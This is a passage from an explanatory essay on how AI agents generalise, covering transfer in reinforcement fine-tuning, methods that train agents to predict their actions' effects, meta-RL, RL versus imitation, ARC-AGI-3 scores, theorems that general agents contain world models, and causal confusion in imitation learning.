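These results show that one model can hold many skills, but by the end the agents had practised in every environment they were tested in. Agents that had trained in two environments and were tested in the other three provide better evidence on transfer. Training in one environment could still hurt their performance in another. Training in TextCraft alone had raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but adding BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA beat those that trained in the reverse order by almost 16 points in TextCraft and 10 in ALFWorld, perhaps because BabyAI gives more helpful feedback and is easier to start with.

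*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes worse results from training in a single environment, which often damaged other abilities beyond recovery, whereas training in all environments at once steadily improved results on every benchmark. Mixing environments is therefore a sensible default, but people still have to foresee what to include, as with domain randomisation.

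### Learning what actions do

Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning uses the environment's responses only as context for the agent's next action. It never trains the agent to predict those responses, though each one records what an action caused. Two recent methods use this information, and both improve transfer.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train agents without any rewards. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the agent tries a few actions the expert didn't take and records what happens. On a travel site, for instance, it might enter an invalid date and get an error message. One version trains the model to predict these results before it learns to imitate the expert. In the other, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, explains in writing why the expert's was better, and learns from that explanation.

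Both versions beat plain imitation in all eight environments tested, with three small models. The advantage often held in unfamiliar settings. In ALFWorld, an 8B Llama model trained by imitation scored 80.5% on familiar kinds of tasks and 63.3% on unfamiliar ones. Learning to predict results raised these scores to 85.9% and 78.1%. Scores also rose on a tool-use benchmark where the test removed functions or arguments the agent needed, but they stayed below 14%.

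When the model explained the expert's actions without having seen what the alternatives led to, its WebShop success rate fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. When it based its explanations on observed results, the rate rose to 58.2% instead. The agent therefore learned something from its own experience that it had not gotten from the demonstrations or its prior knowledge.

The method still depends on people, because their demonstrations determine which states the agent explores and which action counts as better. When Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement fine-tuning, agents with early experience ended up performing better than those that had only imitated, and models that went straight to reinforcement learning performed worst and trained unstably.

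Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, add prediction to reinforcement learning itself. In their method, PaW, the same model learns to choose actions and to predict the next observation, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}$ measures the prediction error, $\bar R$ is the average reward over a group of attempts at one task, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the attempts earn 20% of the maximum, prediction gets a weight of 0.8, and its weight shrinks as the agent improves. The agent has already collected the observations, so training takes only about 2% longer.

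With a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, PaW raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. To check that the model was learning the real consequences of its actions, Lu and colleagues shuffled the observations so that they no longer matched the actions, and most of the gain disappeared. A 3B Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop at first, so ordinary reinforcement learning had few successes to reinforce and left it at 4.0%. With PaW it reached 62.2%, because learning what its actions did eventually led to some successes that could be reinforced.

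Transfer to another environment was weaker. Lu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model only in ALFWorld and then tested it in WebShop, where it succeeded in 5.7% of tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning and in 10.8% with PaW. They take this as evidence that knowledge of consequences generalises across domains. But they also report that the untrained model succeeds in 5.2%, and in 11.3% with a standard prompt to reason before acting. PaW therefore helps in WebShop about as much as a better prompt does, and far less than practice in WebShop itself. The improvement from 66.7% to 76.3% in unseen rooms of ALFWorld is more convincing.

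### Learning to use a second attempt

These transfer scores measure zero-shot generalisation rather than adaptation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, which trains language-model agents to adapt using meta-reinforcement learning, the approach behind DeepMind's AdA.

In LaMer, an agent gets up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting point. After a failure it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. The agent gets credit for an action from the rest of the current attempt and from later ones:

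$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}$$

Here $g^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in attempt $n$, $g^{(m)}$ is the reward from a later attempt $m$, and $\gamma$ is usually 0.6. At that value, if the first attempt fails and the second earns a reward of 1, the actions in the first attempt get a credit of 0.6.

The team trained a 4B Qwen3 model this way and compared it with the best of four ordinary RL methods. The percentages are the share of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

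| Task | Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Ordinary RL agents gained almost nothing from extra attempts, since they mostly repeated their earlier actions. LaMer agents improved a great deal, but did worse than the ordinary agents on the first attempt in two of the three games. The later improvement is worth a weaker first attempt in MineSweeper, where losing does no harm, but not in situations where the first mistake can do damage.

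LaMer also did better than ordinary RL on kinds of chores it hadn't practised. After training on four other kinds in ALFWorld, it completed 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for RL, and 50.2% of tasks with two objects, compared with 36.0%. These chores use the same rooms and commands as the training tasks, so they are mostly new combinations of familiar parts. Jiang and colleagues claim only that LaMer transfers to harder or fairly similar environments, and leave "completely novel environments" to future work. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary RL because its attempts have to run one after another.

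### Practice against imitation

Many researchers think that practice generalises better than imitation. Chu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained some models by reinforcement learning (RL), which works by trial and error, and others by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to copy example answers. The models learned a card game and a street navigation task, and were then tested under changed rules. In the card game, for example, a king counted as 10 in training and as 13 in the test. The models trained by reinforcement learning coped better with the new rules, while those trained on examples tended to keep applying the old ones. However, the reinforcement learning needed some supervised training first so that the model would answer in a usable format.

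*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The simulated tests covered familiar scenes and 15 kinds of unfamiliar ones. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Training | Familiar scenes | New actions | New language | New visuals | All new scenes |
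|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| RL, 2 million steps | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
| RL kept close to imitation, 1 million steps | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 77 |

RL's advantage over imitation was almost entirely in new actions and new language. When only the look of the scene changed, imitation did nearly as well. This makes sense, because a robot that practises gets into positions that no demonstration contains and has to recover from them, but practice in one scene gives it no special knowledge of other colours and textures.

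The last row of the table shows that the two methods work well together. A penalty that kept the policy near the imitating one early in training and then faded halved the practice needed. Simply starting RL from the imitating policy worked less well. After a million steps, it succeeded with new actions 51% of the time, compared with 67% for RL without that start. The study is small, a workshop paper with two training runs for most methods.

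The slogan has also become harder to defend. Poyarkov and colleagues trained an imitating policy on an eighth as many demonstrations as the study they built on, stopped training early, and got a success rate of 62% in new scenes instead of roughly 55%. So part of imitation's apparent weakness probably came from training too much on the same examples. Zhang and colleagues got better generalisation from supervised training when the data included the results of the agent's own actions, which suggests that trying things out matters more than the RL algorithm. RL often generalises better than imitation, but an RL agent can still overfit to its training environment. The BabyAI agent that failed in WebShop had learned its bad habit through RL.

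### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement fine-tuning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. This matters for novel situations, where an agent may need a solution it has never used.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success is

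$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. If training teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell.

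An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only the first.

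The original models might have reached correct answers in mathematics by lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the original model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The researchers also found that a small model could learn to solve problems it previously couldn't by training on a stronger model's solutions. This evidence suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning mostly selects among things the model can already do, and that new abilities come from data the model didn't produce itself.

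NVIDIA researchers replied the same year with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, and trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The trained model solved some kinds of problems that the original had failed at on every attempt. However, NVIDIA's own account of a follow-up method, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, says that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and the model stopped improving or got worse.

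Newer work helps explain the disagreement but doesn't settle it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when none of a model's attempts at a problem is correct, training has nothing to reinforce. Ordinary training therefore can't learn from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this by supplying the structure that makes reward informative. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of coverage to problems that the original model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach to these problems, and if that approach is wrong, extra attempts no longer help. The paper offers a method for preventing this loss but says that the method doesn't discover new kinds of solution.

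Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely, and it can lead to new abilities if something enables a first success. That may be a curriculum, longer training or, as with the Llama model in WebShop, learning to predict the effects of actions. Without such help, reinforcement learning tends to narrow the model's behaviour, which is a handicap when the usual approach fails.

An agent in the world, however, seldom gets 256 attempts and a program that recognises the right one, so raising its chance of success from 2% to 90% may be more useful than any number of solutions it would rarely find. Moreover, Yue and colleagues studied problems that a model answers in one go, and they suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might produce the new experience that their models lacked.

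### Games without instructions

The most demanding public test of such interaction is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules, the controls or the goal, and has to discover them by acting. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so an agent that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves scores low.

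According to the April revision of that paper, the best score by a leading AI model at release was 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A harness shows the model the current state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. Access to earlier play matters a lot in a game without instructions. If a player finds out on move 12 that touching a blue square opens a door, but can no longer consult that discovery by move 200, it has to explore again, which uses extra actions. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The higher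 score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

The foundation rightly uses the standard score to compare models. The higher score is also relevant to whether an AI system can adapt to an unfamiliar game, because people rely on memory too. The higher score suggests that much of the model's difficulty on the standard harness was in keeping track of its discoveries rather than making them.

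Either score is strong evidence that an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules and goals by trial and error, which almost no one could have claimed from the March results. It also makes the disappointing transfer between Xi and colleagues' environments less discouraging, because their agents were far smaller and couldn't practise in the new environment before the test, whereas ARC-AGI-3 rewards an agent for learning as it plays.

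We can't tell from the scores how the model acquired this ability. Like SIMA 2, GPT-6 Astra had first learned from human data, and practice on similar games may have helped. The games are also easier to learn from than many real situations, because their rules stay fixed, the effect of a move is usually visible at once, and a player who loses can start again.

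## Must an agent that can pursue new goals contain a model of its world?

An agent that masters an unfamiliar game has learned something about what its moves do. It may have learned habits that suit only one goal, or a model it could use for any goal in that game.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that agents could do a lot without a model of their world. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot had many parts running in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look instead of remembering. If someone moves a chair, a robot that simply turns away from nearby objects has no map to correct. A historical review with the same title quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation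 at all.

Observation tells a robot about the present, but not what its actions would lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to weigh the chance that the repair fails against the chance that it can't find anyone. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent makes such choices well for enough goals, an outsider can work out an accurate predictive model of the environment from the agent's policy alone. This holds however the agent was designed or trained.

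### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$. This definition is narrower than common usage. Zhu notes that people also apply the term to video generators and to models that predict observations and actions together.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. This last condition means that no mistake is permanent, so the theorem doesn't cover worlds in which an agent can die or destroy something for good. The agent sees the full state, receives its goal as an input, and always does the same thing given the same goal and history.

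A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal links simple goals as sub-goals in a fixed order. A goal can also include alternatives, as with the machine and the engineer. The depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain.

The agent may be imperfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, and the theorem requires that, for every goal of depth up to $n$,

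$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time. An outsider who can put goals to such an agent and see how it responds can then estimate every transition probability. If the true value is $P$, the estimate is off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

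### Reading a probability from a bet

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher wants to discover this figure from the robot's choices alone. She gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- beep, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most $k$ times
- flash a light, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

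The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is whether to beep or flash, and that choice is a bet on how often the door will open.

The researcher repeats the question with different values of $k$. When $k$ is 5, a perfect robot flashes, because the door will almost certainly open more than 5 times. It still flashes when $k$ is 14, because the chance of more than 14 openings is 55%. At 15 it switches to beeping, because the chance of at most 15 openings is 57%. The switch comes at the middle of the range of likely results, and 15 out of 50 is 0.3, the probability the researcher was looking for. She can repeat this for every other state, action and result until she has the whole model.

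An imperfect robot may make the worse bet, but only when the two chances of success are close. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can choose the worse bet only if that bet has at least 90% of the better one's chance of success. The two chances are never that close in this example, whatever the value of $k$, so the robot still switches at 15. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, and the researcher's estimate would be between 0.28 and 0.32. The general bound is looser because it covers every case.

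Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it, and one for the result. The opening signal adds one more, so a goal with 50 pushes has a depth of 101.

This works even if the robot isn't good at every possible goal, because the researcher can work out each probability using about as many goals as there are pushes. Richens and colleagues think this might explain why AI systems sometimes develop abilities nobody trained them for. To do well on a modest set of tasks, an agent may have to learn enough about the world to perform, in principle, any other task in it.

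### Rare consequences can go unlearned

The table shows the bound for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% |

The agent must know fairly well how often common events happen. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could act as if the event never happens.

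If the door's handle comes off on 1% of pushes, the chance that it stays on through 50 pushes is 61%, so even a perfect robot bets that it will. A robot that assumed the handle could never come off would make the same bet, so we can't tell from such bets on 50 pushes whether a robot knows about the risk. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with any failure rate above zero, or with a limit on the length of its goals, may never have to learn some improbable transitions.

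Longer goals require finer knowledge, but the length needed grows quickly as events become rarer. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 needs goals of more than 221 sub-goals before the theorem's error bound falls below the probability of an event with a 1% chance, and about 2.2 million for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. An agent could therefore be excellent by the theorem's standard and not know that one of its routine actions occasionally causes a disaster.

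Longer goals also offset a high failure rate in the bound. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, on goals made up of 901 sub-goals, has the same bound as the agent in the table. Richens and colleagues conclude that even mediocre performance over very long horizons requires an accurate model.

### Agents that care only about the next step

A companion theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. Such an agent can achieve these goals perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the size of any probability.

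The agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely each one is to work. If the left handle gives hot water 60% of the time and the right one 50%, it turns the left handle. It does the same if the figures are 6% and 5%. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses the extreme case in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then equally good, whether the chance of hot water is 1% or 99%.

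Longer goals require more than a ranking of actions because they make the agent compare different kinds of event, such as 20 openings of a door against 30 failures to open. The theorem is still compatible with Brooks's robots. A machine that only has to avoid the next obstacle can do so with good reactions, and nothing in the theorem suggests that it needs more.

### Recovering a model in practice

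Richens and colleagues tried the method in a small, randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could have up to five results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then tested the agents with simpler goals than those in the proof. An agent had to choose between trying to get a certain result many times in a row and trying to avoid it many times in a row. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these tests.

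| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing about the agents. The method still worked because they did well on average.

More experience reduced the error throughout, but longer goals hardly reduced it beyond a depth of 50. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own imperfect knowledge, and the method seems to have recovered nearly everything they knew. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps give about 100 tries of each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries will typically be off by about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error in the last cell.

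However, these agents were model-based, although the recovery method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that one can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't show that an agent trained without a model comes to contain one. That more surprising part of the claim depends on the proof.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

The theorem assumes that an agent never chooses at random and always sees the whole state of its environment, which is unrealistic for most AI systems. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

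Randomness lets an agent hedge. A robot that flips a coin to decide whether to beep or flash will succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, even if it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes's result therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. If $m$ is the number of tries, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

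With 50 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, this allows an error of 0.12 for an event of probability 0.5, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise. For an event of probability 0.01, it allows an error of 0.049, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent that randomises must still know its world, but its knowledge can be less accurate.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when all states look the same to it. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains why it happens. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. They also have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door as often as it needs to. It only has to get the opening bet right. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same wouldn't need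 to know how that world works. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The proof is correct on its own terms, but we can learn little from it about a robot that has to find its way in poor visibility and by a deadline.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't act at random. These goals resemble the ones in the experiment but offer only two alternatives, such as an event happening on a single try or failing to happen $m$ times in a row. If the event has a probability of 0.1, a perfect agent bets on the run of failures until $m$ reaches 22, then switches. For large $m$, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log m / m$, which is faster than in the original bound. Rare events remain a problem, because at a probability of 0.01 a perfect agent doesn't switch until $m$ reaches 459. An agent that can handle only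 shorter goals therefore never has to show whether it knows about the event.

### Competence comes first

The theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at many long goals and shows what its policy must contain. It doesn't show that learning from experience produces such an agent. Richens and colleagues write that the agent must have *learned* its model, but the proof doesn't depend on where the policy came from. If an engineer had written the whole policy by hand, the researcher in the sticky-door example could extract the same probabilities from it.

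The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A researcher could calculate the door's probability from an enormous table listing the right first move for every goal, even though the table itself never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their result supports no deeper claim about what an agent knows. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), therefore slightly overstates what the proof shows, and "contain" would be more accurate than "need".

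There is also a question about how much follows for ordinary agents, since hardly any job consists of pushing a door 50 times and betting on the total. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, presents a result for agents that maximise a single reward, as most RL agents do. It considers someone who knows nothing about an environment and then learns which policy is optimal there. In almost every environment, each state has exactly one best action, so with $S$ states and $A$ actions this person gains

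$$S \log_2 A$$

bits of information. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of such a world takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so the optimal policy reveals only a tiny part of it. An agent may of course know more than its actions reveal, but nobody can infer a complete world model from its success at one task. The post also leaves open whether the information in an agent's actions takes a form inside the agent that deserves the name "world model".

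This result narrows the disagreement with Brooks. Someone who wants a robot for one fixed job can reasonably hope to do without a full model. The case for a model gets stronger as the robot must pursue more goals that nobody set in advance, especially long ones.

Richens and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Within its assumptions, the theorem supports this conclusion if it means that a general agent must have the information that a model contains. The theorem gives weaker support for their view that this is a reason to build agents with explicit world models. Ordinary trial and error, with no separate predictor, might still produce a policy that contains the information, and the proof doesn't show which approach is more efficient. Better evidence on that point comes from experiments such as those in which language-model agents handled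 unfamiliar rooms and chores better after training to predict the effects of their actions.

If success at new goals requires an accurate model, as the theorem implies, then experience can't make an agent reliably general in a world too complicated or unpredictable to model. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent in such a world will have to keep learning as it acts, at whatever speed the world responds.

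The argument so far covers only new goals in a world whose rules stay the same. It applies to the hotel guest who wants to rinse a dog, but not to the guest whose pipes a plumber has swapped. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have a causal model of it. Together, the two theorems imply that coping with a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

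## Can experience teach an agent what causes what?

A change in the world can break some of the regularities an agent has learned and leave others intact. To predict which will still hold, the agent has to know what causes what. Even a very long record of experience may not contain that knowledge.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes as seeing, doing and imagining.

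Questions of association are about which things occur together, such as what share of a clinic's patients with cracked skin have an infection. The answer is usually written $P(Y \mid X)$, and anyone with enough patient records can find it by counting.

A question of intervention is about what would happen if something from outside changed the system, such as how many people would have an infection if a new soap cracked everybody's skin. The notation is $P(Y \mid do(X))$, where $do(X)$ means that something sets $X$ regardless of its usual causes.

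Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, would a patient who had cracked skin and got an infection still have got it if her skin had been healthy?

Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, explain that each level of the causal hierarchy requires more detailed information than the one below. The causal hierarchy theorem makes this precise. In almost every causal system, even perfect knowledge of all the associations leaves some questions about interventions open, and perfect knowledge of all interventions leaves some questions about counterfactuals open. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version in which the exceptions form a "meager" set, meaning one that is negligibly small in a mathematical sense. The theorem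 applies to inference without assumptions, so a learner that already knows, for instance, that infections never crack the skin can learn more from the same records.

A drug trial illustrates the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. Suppose half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and stop everyone else from recovering. If a patient took the drug and stayed ill, she would have stayed ill anyway in the first case and recovered without it in the second. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. An agent has the same difficulty when it tries to determine whether one of its actions caused a particular accident.

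### The same records support two answers

Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients have an infection, and cracked skin appears in 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 90 would have both and 90 would have only cracked skin, so a patient with cracked skin has a 50% chance of being infected.

Now a new soap cracks everyone's skin. The table shows how common infection would be among patients with cracked skin.

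| What causes what | Before the soap | After the soap |
|---|---|---|
| Infections crack the skin | 50% | 10% |
| Cracks let infections in | 50% | 50% |

If infections crack the skin, the soap causes no infections, and the rate among all patients stays at 10%. If cracks let infections in, the soap gives everyone the risk that only people with cracked skin had before. Both explanations fit the clinic's old records perfectly, and would fit ten million more records of the same kind just as well. A hidden common cause, such as a job with a lot of wet work, could also explain the records. In that case, the soap would again leave the infection rate at 10%.

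### Agents that cope with every change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent can't handle a large enough range of such changes unless it has learned an approximate causal model. In their setting, the agent makes a decision based on partial information and receives a score $U$ that depends on the decision and the environment. Something then changes the environment. The agent knows what changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. For every change $\sigma$, its policy $\pi_\sigma$ has to satisfy

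$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta,$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best possible policy after the change and $\delta$ is the largest regret allowed. The changes include fixing any variable at some value, shifting its values, and any random mixture of changes like these.

If the agent manages this, an outsider who knows the scoring rule can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This includes variables the agent never observes, as long as they affect the score. The recovered model is exact if the agent has no regret, and when the regret is small, the model's error grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

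The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision, much like the bets on the sticky door. Suppose a program has to flag infected patients. A missed infection costs 2 points and a false alarm costs 3, so flagging pays when the chance of infection is above 60%. A researcher tells the program that the soap has cracked everyone's skin and that a laboratory accident has also infected a random share $r$ of the patients. If $p$ is the infection rate that the soap alone would produce, the total rate is

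$$r + (1-r)\,p.$$

The researcher increases $r$ until the program starts flagging everyone. If cracks let infections in, $p$ is 0.5 and a good program switches when $r$ reaches 20%. If infections crack the skin, $p$ is 0.1 and it switches at about 56%. A program with low regret has to switch near the right point, so the researcher can infer the direction of cause and effect from the value of $r$ at which it switches.

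Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough for good decisions after any of these changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. She can't experiment on the patients by making random decisions. To judge their risks well, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

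The theorem's main limit is that it covers only decisions that don't alter the environment. It applies to flagging a patient, for example, but not to treating her or to most of what a robot does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because they made this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to some sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

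The range of changes is also far wider than any real agent could handle. An agent that handles fewer changes may need less causal knowledge, and an agent with some regret may miss weak causal links. The theorem does not cover changes that introduce new variables, such as the touch panel that replaces the hotel guest's shower handle.

Like the theorem on goals, this one doesn't show that training will produce the knowledge it requires. Richens and Everitt point out that reward across many environments gives an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but the agent can't tell which model is right if its training data fit several. This seriously qualifies the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because a stronger incentive can't supply the missing information.

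### Why new goals are easier

The clinic example also shows why an agent needs to know less to handle a new goal. Suppose the clinic decides to deduct only 1 point for a false alarm. Flagging is then worthwhile when the chance of infection is above a third, so the program should flag every patient with cracked skin, because their chance is 50%. That figure is all the program needs, and it is the same whether cracked skin causes infection or infection causes cracked skin. When the soap arrives, the program also needs to know which causes which.

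An agent whose actions change the world needs more than associations to pursue a new goal, because it has to know what its actions lead to. But it can learn this for the world as it is without knowing how other changes to the world would affect those results. Richens and colleagues take the two theorems as a hint that Pearl's levels have a counterpart for agents, in which different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

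### More information, worse driving

An agent that learns by copying can mistake an effect for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If it can see the dashboard, it may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts most of the recorded braking correctly. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road instead and drives better.

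*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder, a common cause that the learner doesn't take into account. The hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light.

The researchers tested this on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as well. In the Atari games, that action appeared as a small number on the screen. Both networks predicted the expert almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. When they acted on their own, the network with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never did as well. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert better.

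De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that shows the same pattern. A network that could see the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons because the collision counts varied a lot between runs and the experiment didn't test the cause directly.

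The proposed remedy is trial and error. The researchers train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and compare the total rewards. Inputs that go with higher rewards are probably real causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the right inputs and nearly closed the gap within tens of episodes. In Pong, it learned to ignore the number on the screen and use the ball and paddles. These results support learning from experience, because a few dozen trials corrected a mistake that was not apparent from the demonstrations.

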